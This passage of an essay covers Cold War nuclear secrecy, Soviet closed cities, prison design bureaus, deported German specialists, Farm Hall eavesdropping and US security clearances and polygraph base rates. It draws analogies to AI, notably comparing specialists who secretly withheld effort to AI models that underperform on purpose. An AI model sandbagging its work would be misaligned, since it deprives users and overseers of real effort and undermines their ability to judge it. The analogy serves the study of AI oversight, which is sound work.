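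Compartments were not secure at the other sites either. George Koval spied at Oak Ridge and at a plant in Dayton, Ohio, where his job checking radiation levels took him from building to building. Pazzanese reports in *Lessons for Today's Cold War 2* that Vladimir Putin honoured Koval after his death and credited him with the "recipe" for a mechanism in the first Soviet bomb.

That bomb, tested in August 1949, was a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Frank Close, a biographer of Fuchs, judges that Fuchs's information formed the basis of the Soviet project, according to The Spectator's *How Klaus Fuchs’s treachery may have averted Armageddon*. Even so, Georgy Flerov, a physicist who had worked on the Soviet bomb, said the leak saved one or two years at most, in an interview recounted in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates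 of about two years for all the atomic spies together.

Flerov had an obvious reason to play down the spies' share of the credit. But even with a stolen design, Soviet workers had to produce the uranium, reactors and plutonium themselves. Igor Kurchatov, who directed the project, also had to check the stolen information in a laboratory before he could rely on it.

Fuchs confessed in January 1950, after American codebreakers had read Soviet cables that pointed to him, and served nine years of a fourteen-year sentence. Hall never stood trial. The public learned about him only when the government released the decrypted cables in the mid-1990s, according to Pruitt on History.com. Fuchs's exposure may also have undone some of the Soviet Union's gains. Four days after Fuchs signed his confession, President Truman told the Atomic Energy Commission to continue work on the hydrogen bomb. According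 to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), it is unclear how much the case affected that order, but it certainly influenced Truman's next one.

### The Soviet nuclear cities

About 730,000 people lived in the ten Soviet nuclear cities in 1998, and some 130,000 of them worked in the main nuclear facilities (Bunn, Bukharin and colleagues, *Retooling Russia's Nuclear Cities*, 1998). Sokova's *Russia's Ten Nuclear Cities* gives a lower total of 600,000. To control the specialists, the state had therefore fenced in several times as many other people. Two of the cities, Sarov and Snezhinsk, designed warheads, three others assembled them, and the remaining five produced highly enriched uranium or plutonium.

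Soviet officials worked hard to hide where these cities were. They left them off maps and named each after another town, with a number added. Sarov was first called Arzamas-60, but it lay 60 kilometres from Arzamas, so they changed the number to 16. The plutonium plant at Ozersk stands beside a lake partly because Kurchatov worried that steam would reveal its location. In November 1945 he wrote to Lavrenti Beria, the security chief who oversaw the project, that cooling towers would give off clouds of steam in winter and that lake water could cool the plant instead. Others objected that a lake was a landmark for enemy pilots, and Kurchatov answered that the region had many lakes of similar shape.

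Siddiqi (2021) argues in *Atomized urbanism* that the closed cities took their physical isolation and evasive language from the Gulag, the Soviet system of prison camps. Prisoners also did much of the building, and anyone who had seen a site became a security problem. The security police, later called the KGB, avoided sending prisoners to the sites if their sentences would soon end. When construction finished, the police moved the prisoners to remote camps at Vorkuta, and after release sent them to the far north or Central Asia. Some could not return to central Russia until 1955.

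The permanent staff lived much better. Lev Altshuler, a physicist at Sarov, recalled high salaries, good supplies and families who lacked nothing. Life in Ozersk was hard at first, but after Stalin's death in 1953 the state built new apartments and cinemas there. For a time, cars and household appliances were between two and twenty times as common there as in the Soviet Union generally. These details come from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Closed Cities* (2017).

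Staff also became freer to travel in the 1950s, although the state paid workers a bonus of half a month's salary if they spent the holidays inside the city. In 1957 every resident got a pass to leave for a day at any time. By then the Soviet Union had nuclear-armed missiles, and its survival depended less on keeping its programme secret. Many residents had come to value the fence because it kept other people out. When the government asked the people of Ozersk in 1989 and 1999 whether to open the city, they voted to keep it closed, and half of the nuclear scientists said they would leave if it opened.

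Scientists inside Sarov did not have the freedom to share information that Oppenheimer had argued for at Los Alamos. They wrote their reports by hand because managers did not trust typists, and they called neutrons "zero points". Uranium had different code names at different plants, and the names changed periodically. When the physicist Andrei Sakharov visited Sarov in 1949, his colleague Yakov Zeldovich told him that the less he knew about other people's secrets, the better off he would be. Yuli Khariton, the chief designer, had taken on the burden of knowing everything.

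Mikhail Gladyshev, who ran the shop that purified plutonium at Ozersk, recalled that his staff put the product in a box and sent it on without knowing how much was inside. Even after he became the plant's chief engineer, only the director knew the production plans. He wrote that the secrecy often endangered workers. Too much plutonium in one container can start a chain reaction, so the people filling it needed to know the quantity, just as the staff at Oak Ridge had needed to know about water.

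### What foreign intelligence learned

Secrecy hid the work inside the complex much better than it hid the complex. By 1965 American intelligence had correctly identified every Soviet centre that produced uranium or plutonium for weapons. It also knew about the warhead laboratory at Sarov and several assembly plants. Spy planes and satellites photographed the buildings, which were too large to conceal. Until a 1963 treaty banned tests above ground, aircraft and ground stations also collected radioactive debris from Soviet explosions, from which American laboratories could work out what materials a bomb contained and how efficient it was.

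People who had left the complex provided much of the early information. German and Austrian scientists who had worked on the Soviet project after the war gave the West much of its first data on the sites, the people in charge and the technical methods, even though the Soviet authorities had kept them away from weapons work and made them wait two years before going home. According to the National Security Archive, the CIA also had a report from someone who had worked on the construction site at Krasnoyarsk-26, a closed city in Siberia with plutonium reactors deep inside a mountain.

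Recruiting someone still inside was much harder. The KGB claimed that it stopped Western services from planting agents in the late 1940s and early 1950s, and that those services then had to rely on diplomats, tourists and visiting scientists, whom its officers could follow. The KGB was partly praising itself, but the gaps in American knowledge support its account. Analysts could estimate how much electricity a uranium plant used, but not how efficiently the plant used it, so its output remained very uncertain.

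American intelligence analysts made their worst mistake about the centrifuge, which enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas and needs far less electricity than the older method, gaseous diffusion. A pilot plant opened in the closed city of Novouralsk in 1957, and a full industrial plant was running by 1964. In July of that year, the analysts judged that significant production by centrifuge was unlikely.

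The centrifuge also shows how a state can hide a factory and still lose the knowledge behind it. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on the machine in the Soviet Union, went home and patented the design in the West. Soviet officials thought he had stolen a Soviet invention, but they kept quiet because a protest would have revealed that they were using the design. Their silence protected the plant's secret for more than 30 years, but it also meant that the Soviet Union could not patent its centrifuge abroad. One participant in the programme later complained bitterly about the damage to the economy and morale.

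Soviet and American guards faced different conditions, so this doesn't show that the Soviet guards were better. The design that leaked from Los Alamos fitted into a few documents, and the Soviet Union was then a wartime ally with sympathisers among the staff. The Soviet cities were protecting large industrial processes from a country that had few sympathisers inside them. The Soviet cities also held people for years, whereas Los Alamos allowed leave, and the scientists who had come from Britain went home when the war ended.

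### The price of secrecy

Secrecy did the most harm to people who did not work at the plants. The plutonium plant at Ozersk dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River. Villagers downstream depended on the river and kept drinking from it because they did not know it was dangerous. In September 1957 a tank of waste exploded at the plant and contaminated a large area to the north-east. The authorities moved about 10,000 people away over the next two years and told the public nothing. The exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev described the accident in a British magazine in 1976, but the Soviet government admitted it only in 1989. The CIA had received reports of it long before and had also kept them secret.

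The state also paid for a second warhead laboratory, Snezhinsk, so that work could continue if an attack destroyed Sarov, and so that the two would compete. This duplication may have been worth the money. Secrecy caused a less useful kind of waste by keeping competent people out of decisions. Soviet leaders often excluded experts when choosing a site or settling a budget, accepting the risk of a mistake to avoid the risk of a leak.

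The closed cities had relied on one customer, and after 1991 its orders for weapons collapsed and wages came months late. Vladimir Nechai, the director at Snezhinsk, killed himself in 1996, and reportedly wrote in a note that he was ashamed to face his unpaid staff. In July 1998 thousands of workers at Sarov went on strike. At two weapons institutes in Moscow, two-thirds of the staff had reportedly left for better jobs. But people in the closed cities had few other employers and could rarely afford an apartment elsewhere, while the access rules and remote locations deterred investors. Foreign governments paid for some civilian work in the cities.

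The old controls had left Russia with tens of thousands of underpaid people who knew how to make nuclear weapons. Bunn and colleagues credited these experts' pride and patriotism, rather than the fences, with preventing a disaster until then.

### Did the science cities pay off?

The longer-term economic record is better than these troubles suggest. *The long-run effects of R&D place-based policies* (Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia, 2020) studies 95 Russian towns that the Soviet government built or developed around research, mostly for military purposes. The effect of such a policy is hard to assess because the government might have chosen places that would have prospered anyway. The paper argues that planners chose sites largely for secrecy and ease of control, and gave little thought to economic prospects.

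They then matched the science cities with ordinary towns that had resembled them when the programme began, based on population at several dates back to 1897, nearby factories, universities, distance from a railway, climate and location. This gave them 79 municipalities with a science city and 61 without, since one ordinary town could match several science cities.

By 2010 the share of residents with a university degree was about 4.5 percentage points higher in the science cities than in the places they were matched with. The science cities also had more patent filings, and more of their jobs were in research and computing. CEPR's *Long-run effects of R&D place-based policies*, a separate summary of the final results, reports that skilled workers in the science cities earned about $250 a month more and low-skilled workers $100 to $120 more.

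Current subsidies do not seem to explain most of this. Russia resumed support for 14 of the towns in the 2000s. When the economists left those towns out, the advantage in education and pay remained, though the advantage in patents fell by more than half. Ageing Soviet scientists who stayed do not account for all of the advantage either, because among people born after 1965, the science cities still led by about three percentage points in the share with degrees. The economists think that skilled people were slow to move away after 1991 and that their presence made the towns more productive.

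These benefits are weak evidence about the effects of closing a city. Only about a fifth of the science-city municipalities in the data were closed, and the economists compared those with other closed towns, usually ones with military bases. Their method therefore measures the effect of concentrating scientists in a town and largely removes the effect of closing it. The economists excluded four of the ten nuclear cities, including Seversk and Zheleznogorsk, because they had no suitable match. Wage data were also missing for closed cities.

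The comparison also cannot show whether Russia as a whole gained, because the places the scientists came from lost them. Repeating the experiment with people who are free to refuse would also be expensive. The economists tentatively estimate that attracting skilled workers on the same scale would take a subsidy of about 150 per cent of the local wage.

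## Scientists made to work in custody

Stalin's secret police brought scientists together by arresting them, which looked cheaper than paying them. From the late 1920s to the 1950s, the police ran prison laboratories, known in slang as sharashkas, where imprisoned engineers designed bombers, rocket engines and telephone scramblers. After the Second World War, the Soviet government tried a milder version with German specialists, whom it deported to the Soviet Union and then paid well.

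Custody keeps experts in place, but the captor also wants their ideas and cannot see any they withhold. A test flight can show that an aircraft is good enough, but not whether its designer could have made a better one. In *Serving Two Dictators*, a study of the deported Germans that draws on Soviet archives, Mick writes that nobody can know whether a scientist is unwilling or unable to be creative. AI developers have the same difficulty with models that underperform on purpose.

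### Tupolev, Korolev and the sharashka

The first aircraft sharashka opened in Moscow's Butyrka prison at the end of 1929. Its inmates included Nikolai Polikarpov, a fighter designer under sentence of death. He and another prisoner, Dmitry Grigorovich, designed a fighter there that flew within months, and the state freed Polikarpov in 1931. In the Great Terror of 1937–38 the police arrested many more engineers, including Andrei Tupolev, the country's leading aircraft designer, and Sergei Korolev, a 31-year-old rocket engineer.

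It is unclear whether the police arrested such people for their skills. *Science in the Sharashki*, an article in the magazine *Lateral*, presents the system as the Bolsheviks' solution for experts they needed but did not trust. The historian Asif Siddiqi's research on the sharashkas supports a similar view for certain professions. According to David-Fox's summary of it in *From Bounded to Juxtapositional* (2016), the police wrongly believed that forced labour cost nothing, and went after people in "useful" fields, such as geologists, whom they "recruited" for mining by arresting them.

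The cases of Tupolev and Korolev fit this less well. Tupolev sat in prison for more than a year before the police put him to work. They sent Korolev to a gold mine in Kolyma, in the far north-east, where he nearly died. They shot Georgy Langemak, a senior colleague at Korolev's institute who had helped develop what became the Katyusha rocket. A state that was arresting rocket engineers to use their skills would have treated them better.

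Tupolev's prison bureau eventually moved into his former offices in Moscow. When the police asked him to list the arrested specialists he knew, he worried that they might arrest anyone on the list who was still free. He later told a fellow prisoner that he had written down everyone he could think of, about 200 names, and that nearly all of them turned out to be in prison already. Korolev, a former student of his, joined the bureau from the camps in 1940.

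The government decided what kind of aircraft it wanted, prisoners designed it, and police officers ran the building. The prisoners ate far better than people in the camps. They could be released if they succeeded and sent back to the camps if they failed. One team, under Vladimir Petlyakov, produced a high-altitude fighter that flew in December 1939. The air force then decided it needed a dive bomber, so the team converted the design into the Pe-2. Soviet factories built about 11,000 of them. Petlyakov went free in 1940 and won a Stalin Prize the next year. Tupolev's bomber, the Tu-2, first flew in January 1941, and the authorities released him that July.

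Tasks like these suited captors who were not engineers. Harrison points out in *The Market for Inventions* that Soviet officials knew less about technology than the designers they funded and were poorly placed to judge them. But an official could read a test pilot's report without understanding how the wing worked. Testing also limited the danger of sabotage, which was the charge against many of these prisoners. The air force let its pilots fly what the prisoners designed, so either the officials did not believe the charge or they trusted the tests to catch any tampering.

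Other work had no such test. In some camps, prisoners staffed medical laboratories. In *Medical Research in Stalin's Gulag* (2016), the historian Golfo Alexopoulos argues that captivity distorted their science because they had to produce work agreeable to the camp administrators. At Marfino, a sharashka on the edge of Moscow, the linguist Lev Kopelev had to identify an anonymous caller to the American embassy by comparing a recording with the voices of suspects. Almost the only check on his answer was a confession, which the secret police could also get from innocent people.

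The state probably gained nothing from custody, even where the aircraft flew. The arrests had broken up working design teams, and the prison bureaus reassembled only some of them. Korolev did his most important work, including the rocket that launched Sputnik, after his release in 1944.

### The Germans deported in October 1946

On the night of 21 October 1946, Soviet soldiers and police put about 2,300 German specialists and their families on trains to the Soviet Union. Others, including most of the nuclear scientists, had gone in 1945, some of them willingly. Mick counts about 3,000 specialists in all. Many had already been working for the Soviet authorities in occupied Germany, and they regarded the deportation as a breach of contract. Kurt Magnus, one of the rocket specialists, called their situation a "Gulag-de-luxe". They were not convicts, and they drew high salaries and put on concerts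 and plays, but they could not change jobs or leave the country.

The rocket specialists, under Helmut Gröttrup, spent their first six months documenting the V-2, the missile that Germany had fired at London. The Soviet Union tested its first V-2s in late 1947, and the Germans then moved to Gorodomlya, an island in a lake between Moscow and Leningrad. There they designed the R-10, a successor with a longer range and a heavier payload, and worked on several later missiles. The US Department of Defense's *Early History of the Soviet Missile Program (1945-1953)* reports that, as far as the Germans knew, the Soviet Union built none of these missiles. A Soviet team was apparently designing a rival to the R-10 at the same time. The Germans knew this rival as the Korolev rocket, after the former prisoner, who was now a chief designer at their parent institute.

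The CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1957) describes a similar arrangement for the nuclear scientists. The Soviet authorities assigned the same projects to two groups, one mixed German and Soviet and the other entirely Soviet. The Soviet group received the German results before anyone used them, but its own results seldom if ever went to the mixed group. This gives the captor a second opinion on everything the captives hand in. However, it requires domestic experts nearly as good as the captives, and a state that has such experts no longer needs the captives very much.

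The clearest German success came early, when Nikolaus Riehl's group at Elektrostal, near Moscow, made pure uranium metal. Their first method, which used calcium to strip the oxygen from uranium oxide, gave unsatisfactory metal even after many changes. They then started from uranium tetrafluoride instead, and by the middle of 1946 the plant was producing a ton of metal a month. The CIA thought the group had probably brought Soviet uranium production forward by six to twelve months. Riehl's employers could check the group's work by weighing the metal and measuring its purity. They gave him more than 250,000 roubles in prizes and bonuses.

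The rocket designers' contribution is harder to judge. The American history credits them with advancing the Soviet programme by years, while some later accounts call their influence after 1947 marginal. Much of this disagreement may be about timing. Soviet engineers could use the V-2 documents at once, but a missile that existed only on paper could offer them little more than ideas.

### Holding back

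In the first two years many of the Germans worked hard because they thought finishing the job would get them home. When they finished, the ministries gave them extra money and new targets. Some specialists on Gorodomlya had begun to limit their creative work as early as 1947, and after 1949 many leading scientists refused new responsibilities. They did what their contracts required and stopped suggesting anything. Gröttrup and most of his group declined to work on a new anti-aircraft system. The specialists who agreed to do it went to another laboratory and got home several years after the last of those who had declined.

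Harrison (2005) notes in *A Soviet Quasi-Market* that, in theory, a dictator cannot credibly promise to let people keep the rewards of their work, so they should work only for quick returns. Yet Soviet inventors of jet engines invested in long projects, which Harrison attributes to reputation making the later rewards believable. Whereas the Germans saw good work lead to more work, the prisoners in Tupolev's bureau could likewise see that designers whose aircraft flew were released.

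The evidence that they held back on purpose is fairly good but open to doubt. Part of it comes from memoirs by people who had reason to prefer a story of quiet resistance to one of serving Stalin well. Soviet records from the time support them. One factory director noted in December 1949 that his key experts no longer did creative work or made suggestions. But managers who missed targets had reason to blame the foreigners. Isolation was also making the Germans' knowledge obsolete, so a specialist who offered nothing new in 1950 may have been holding back, out of date or both.

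The Germans' attitudes did not reliably predict how hard they worked. At one factory, some of them celebrated Hitler's birthday in 1948. A specialist there said he could not live among enemies, but the Soviet official who recorded the remark also recorded that he worked well. Ferdinand Brandner, who had been an ardent Nazi, drove his department hard on a turboprop engine, and colleagues who thought he was breaking ranks hated him for it. At another factory, most of the Germans stopped speaking to an antifascist because he was too keen on his work.

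Stricter discipline on Gorodomlya reduced the go-slow without ending it, and managers stripped German team leaders of their influence by spreading their teams among Soviet colleagues. Punishment was inconsistent. Soviet courts gave two men 25 years in prison for leading half-day strikes in 1950, yet a year earlier thirteen specialists at another institute had stayed away from work for a week without being punished. Mick concludes that high pay and privileges did more for creativity than threats.

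Mick describes strikes, refusals and idling, but nobody who damaged equipment or falsified results. Undetected sabotage would not appear in the archives. Still, a saboteur risked a long sentence, and a specialist who wanted to go home could do the bare minimum much more safely.

### What the Germans told the West

The Soviet authorities let the Germans' knowledge go out of date before sending them home. In the autumn of 1952 they gathered most of the nuclear scientists at Sukhumi on the Black Sea, took them off secret work and let them publish for the first time since their arrival. The first group left in March 1955. Most of the rocket specialists had gone by 1953, but some guidance experts had to stay until at least 1956.

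Western intelligence had spent years preparing for the scientists' return. *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, by Henry Lowenhaupt of the CIA, explains how British and American analysts located them from their censored letters. One group wrote a great deal about the weather. Analysts compared their descriptions with Soviet weather charts for the same days, and after about a dozen comparisons only one stretch of the Urals fitted them all. They then checked a letter about a train journey against the timetables, which narrowed the search to the area around Kyshtym, close to the plutonium plant at Ozersk.

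Several of the best-known scientists, including Manfred von Ardenne and the Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz, did not respond to Western approaches when they returned, but many of their staff did. Riehl defected as soon as he learned that he could not keep the money from his Stalin Prize, which is much the same problem that Harrison describes. Lowenhaupt recalls that the interrogators obtained unbelievably rich technical detail despite the long wait. The returning scientists described the nickel barriers that Soviet plants used to enrich uranium and helped identify one of those plants, which some former prisoners of war knew only as "Kefirstadt", after the local soft drink.

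Parts of the German theory looked strangely familiar to the analysts. Someone then compared it with Klaus Fuchs's wartime papers and found that the Germans had been working from them. Soviet officials had shown the captives stolen secrets in order to make use of them, and the captives brought back evidence of the theft.

Keeping the Germans apart from Soviet projects protected secrets better than delaying their return. According to Paul Maddrell's thesis, *Britain's exploitation of Occupied Germany for scientific and technical intelligence*, about 3,000 specialists returned between 1949 and 1958. Their most valuable information included the locations of atomic plants and laboratories, which do not go out of date quickly. Their assessments of Soviet science were expert but old.

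German rocket specialists who had worked in the Soviet Union could tell the West a great deal about the missiles they had designed themselves, but the Soviet Union was building different ones. The CIA's *Rocket and Aircraft Development at Branch No. 1, Institute 88, Gorodomlya Island* lists the Germans who attended a planning conference in December 1948 and the accuracy they were aiming for. Yet *Soviet Guided Missile Capabilities and Probable Programs* (1955) admits that in October 1954, when most of the specialists were already home, American analysts still had no firm intelligence on what specific Soviet missiles could do.

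### Listening at Farm Hall

Britain held ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, from July 1945 to January 1946, but gave them no work. Intelligence officers listened through hidden microphones to find out how close Germany had come to an atomic bomb. The internment also kept the scientists out of Soviet hands.

Eavesdropping can reveal what unwilling experts know, because people who would mislead an interrogator may be frank with a colleague. The most revealing conversations took place on the evening of 6 August, when the scientists heard about Hiroshima. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist among them, at first refused to believe that the bomb was nuclear. He then told the chemist Otto Hahn that such a weapon would need about a ton of uranium-235, many times the true amount. Eight days later he gave his colleagues a lecture in which he got the physics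 largely right.

The same evening, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested that German physicists had failed to build a bomb because they had not really wanted to. Hahn said he did not believe it, and historians have argued about the claim ever since. If Heisenberg had known how to make a bomb and hidden this from Hitler, he should have had the right figure ready, so his mistake suggests that he had never done the calculation carefully. But Hahn reminded him that he had once spoken of 50 kilograms, which is close to the correct figure, and Heisenberg did not clearly explain the discrepancy.

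The scientists may have suspected the microphones. In July one of them, Kurt Diebner, wondered aloud whether there were any in the house. Heisenberg laughed and said that the British were too old-fashioned for Gestapo methods. He may have meant it, or said it for the British to hear. The conversations on the evening of 6 August are less doubtful, because the news surprised the scientists and a proud physicist is unlikely to have made such an error on purpose in front of his rivals. Their later remarks are less trustworthy, because within two days they had drawn up a joint statement about their wartime work. The listeners also transcribed only the passages they thought important and reused the recording discs, so nobody can now check what they left out.

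## Security clearances: deciding whom to trust

Governments cannot constantly monitor everyone who does secret work, so they try to judge in advance who will keep a secret. The American system of security clearances is the best-documented attempt. In October 2022, about 5.4 million people were eligible to see classified information or hold a sensitive post, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a study by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). About 5 million of them worked for the Defense Department or its contractors.

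### From sponsor to appeal

People can apply for a clearance only if a government agency, or a company with a classified contract, sponsors them for a post that needs one. The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire, traditionally the SF-86 form, about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Many questions go back seven or ten years, and lying on the form is a crime.

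Investigators then check the answers. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts 95 per cent of federal background investigations, according to *DISA director pledges to get government's background checking system on track* (Lopez, 2024). For a Secret clearance, it mostly searches criminal, credit and other records. For Top Secret, investigators also interview the applicant, colleagues, neighbours and former spouses. The CIA, the NSA and some other agencies add a polygraph test, which records heart rate and other bodily reactions while the person answers questions.

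An official called an adjudicator reads the file and decides. Since 2017 adjudicators across the government have used the 13 guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4, or SEAD-4. These cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of computers. Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it. Unpaid debts, for example, count against an applicant, but less so if they came from a divorce or an illness and the applicant is paying them off. The adjudicator is supposed to weigh the whole person and must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security, so in practice applicants have to show that they are trustworthy.

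When an adjudicator intends to deny a clearance to a contractor's employee, the employee gets a written statement of reasons. The employee can reply in writing or ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. At the hearing, the employee can bring a lawyer and question witnesses, and can take an unfavorable decision to an appeal board. Government employees also get reasons and can appeal. The ordinary courts offer little help, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance and that judges should generally leave the decision to the agency.

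A clearance makes a person eligible to see secrets in general. To see a particular secret, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know" it for their work. The need-to-know rule is the modern form of Groves's compartmentalisation, but it has been much looser. The Moynihan Commission, which reviewed government secrecy in the 1990s, found that officials seldom applied it strictly outside special programmes that keep a list of who may have access.

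Agencies can reduce the risk by clearing fewer people, which doesn't require predicting anyone's behaviour. In the year to October 2014, they checked whether employees still needed their access, and the number of cleared people fell from 5.1 million to 4.5 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* (2015).

### Months of waiting

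A defence contractor's employee waits an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 for Secret, according to ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for cleared workers. Earlier in the 2026 fiscal year, ClearanceJobs (2026) reported averages of 227 and 156 days. The investigation takes 97 of the 243 days, and adjudication takes another 126.

Investigations have become much faster across the government. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that runs vetting reform, reports that investigation times fell from 157 to 60 days for Top Secret clearances and from 68 to 40 days for Secret, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. GAO checked older official timeliness data from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found that 86 per cent of it was inaccurate. The main cause was a calculation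 method that made the process look shorter than it was, which affected 95 per cent of clearances across the government.

Even so, the system has improved. In the years after 2014, the backlog reached about 750,000 cases and a Top Secret clearance took two years on average, as a member recalled at a hearing of the Senate Intelligence Committee (2024). DCSA's backlog was about 152,000 in mid-2026, up from 98,000 in January.

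Agencies avoid the delay by letting people start work before their vetting is finished. About 80 per cent of workers going through federal vetting, a group that includes many who need no clearance, can begin after a preliminary decision based on their forms, fingerprints and a few quick checks. The Performance Accountability Council bases that estimate on replies from about half the agencies.

Investigations are inexpensive for a government, at somewhat over $5,000 for Top Secret in recent years and a few hundred dollars for Secret. The total cost is uncertain because, as ClearanceJobs notes, the spending that agencies report varies widely from year to year. The waiting probably costs more than the investigations. An engineer who needs a clearance to do the job may spend eight months on other work or take a job elsewhere.

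### The base-rate problem

Even if the process were quick and cheap, it would be hard to pick out the few future spies among a great many loyal people. The base rate is how common a trait is in a group before anyone is tested for it. When the base rate is very low, even a good test flags mostly innocent people, who are called false positives.

Three numbers determine how many of the flagged people are guilty. Let *p* be the base rate, *d* the share of guilty people whom the test flags, and *f* the share of innocent people whom it flags. Then:

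share of flagged people who are guilty = (*p* × *d*) ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The top of the fraction is the guilty people the test flags, and the bottom is everyone it flags. If *p* is tiny, the innocent group is so large that even a small *f* means most of the people flagged are innocent.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by an expert committee that advised the Energy Department on screening staff at its nuclear laboratories, gives an example in which 10 of 10,000 employees are spies. Examiners can choose how strong a reaction counts as failing the test. If they set the threshold low enough to catch most of the spies, many loyal employees also fail. Raising it enough to spare the loyal employees lets most of the spies pass.

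| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

At the low threshold, *d* is 0.8 and *f* is about 0.16, so the formula gives 0.0008 ÷ (0.0008 + 0.1598), or about 0.005, which means that roughly one in 200 people who fail is a spy. At the high threshold, about one in 20 is. The test then classifies more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly, but eight of the ten spies keep their access. For half of the people who fail to be spies, with the test still catching eight of the ten, *f* would have to fall to about 0.0008, which is 200 times lower than at the low threshold.

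The example assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen liar would have a more suspicious chart than a randomly chosen truthful person nine times out of ten. The committee thought the polygraph would be less accurate in real screening. All 57 studies that it used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes, where a question such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a clear answer. In screening, examiners ask whether a person has ever revealed a secret to anyone unauthorised, and an honest employee may not be sure. Spies can also practise for the test. Ana Montes and Marta Velazquez, two Americans who spied for Cuba, took practice polygraphs there in 1985.

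Doctors also use imperfect tests to screen for uncommon diseases, but they usually have a more accurate second test for patients who test positive. The committee found no such test for spies. It concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate for agencies to rely on when screening employees, and that if an agency used them anyway, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation. That is roughly what happened to Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who was selling secrets to Russia. He failed a routine test in October 1995, investigators looked into his travel and bank accounts, and the FBI arrested him 13 months later.

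The committee accepted that polygraphs probably deter some people and prompt others to confess, although both effects depend on employees believing that the machine works. If security managers believe it too, they may relax other precautions. The Energy Department later cut its screening programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

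The same arithmetic applies to the rest of a background investigation. Debt, heavy drinking and relatives abroad are far more common than espionage. An adjudicator who refuses everyone with large debts will turn away some future spies, but also many people who would never have disclosed secrets.

### How rare spies are, and when they turn

The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) has studied known spies for decades. The Pentagon set it up in 1986 after learning that John Walker, a Navy radio operator with access to codes, had been selling secrets to the Soviet Union for nearly 20 years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig 2017), PERSEREC's most recent large study, found 209 Americans who had committed espionage or related offenses between 1947 and 2015.

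These data give a rough base rate. Of the people who began spying between 1990 and 2015, 37 held a clearance at the time. About 4.5 million people held clearances in 2014, which implies about one known spy for every 120,000 cleared people. The true rate could be lower, because many more than 4.5 million people held a clearance at some point in those 25 years, or higher, because some spies were never caught. Even if only one spy in ten was caught, the rate would be one in 12,000. At that rate, a polygraph with the low threshold would flag about 2,400 loyal employees for every spy it detected, compared with 200 in the Research Council's example.

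Spies are presumably more common in posts with the most valuable secrets, so screening a small group there makes more sense than screening everyone. But a failed polygraph would not be strong evidence of guilt at any plausible rate of spying.

Most of the spies in Herbig's data also seem to have passed their vetting before they did anything wrong. Of the 209 cases, 186 were classic espionage, which means passing national defence information to a foreign government, and 134 of those 186 people (72 per cent) held a clearance when they began. Heuer's explanation, in *The Insider Espionage Threat*, is that a serious betrayal usually needs an opportunity, a motive, some weakening of conscience or fear, and then an event that sets it off, such as a divorce or a dismissal. An investigator can find an applicant's current debts but can't predict a divorce ten years later. For example, Benjamin Bishop,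 a retired Army officer working as a contractor with a Top Secret clearance, was 59 when he met the 27-year-old Chinese graduate student to whom he later passed secrets.

Holding a clearance at the start does not prove that the vetting was right, though. Some spies joined a foreign service first and sought access later. Marta Velazquez recruited Ana Montes to spy for Cuba when both were graduate students, and Montes became the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba. A Cuban intelligence officer told Kendall Myers to seek a job with access to secrets, and he got a Top Secret clearance at the State Department. Better vetting might have stopped them. Existing vetting may have stopped Glenn Shriver, whom Chinese intelligence officers had paid to apply to the State Department and the CIA. The FBI arrested him in 2010 before he got into either.

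Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers* reports that foreign services recruited fewer than a quarter of the 148 spies in an earlier Pentagon database. About three-fifths volunteered, and friends or relatives recruited most of the rest. So a search for suspicious foreign contacts before hiring will miss many spies, because they have none at that stage.

Some of the traits in the guidelines are more common among spies. Fischer reports that 39 per cent of them had foreign relatives, a substantially higher share than among cleared people in general. But in most of those cases the relative played no part in the recruitment, and usually came from a friendly country. At least 42 per cent had abused drugs or alcohol, but we cannot tell how useful a warning that is without the figure for cleared people who never spied. Martin and Mercer write in RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*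 that many personnel security practices have little solid evidence behind them.

Clearances also cover a shrinking share of espionage. Of the offenders Herbig studied, 18 per cent of those who began spying before 1980 held no clearance at the time, compared with 43 per cent of those who began after 1989. Some of those without clearances relied on a cleared accomplice. Others sold export-controlled equipment or passed unclassified information, which they could obtain without being vetted. Much of what a rival would want from an AI company is likewise unclassified, though commercially secret.

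### The loyalty boards and the lavender scare

A system that must refuse many harmless people to stop one spy gives officials wide discretion over whom to refuse. In the late 1940s and 1950s, they used it largely to refuse people because of their political opinions and private lives.

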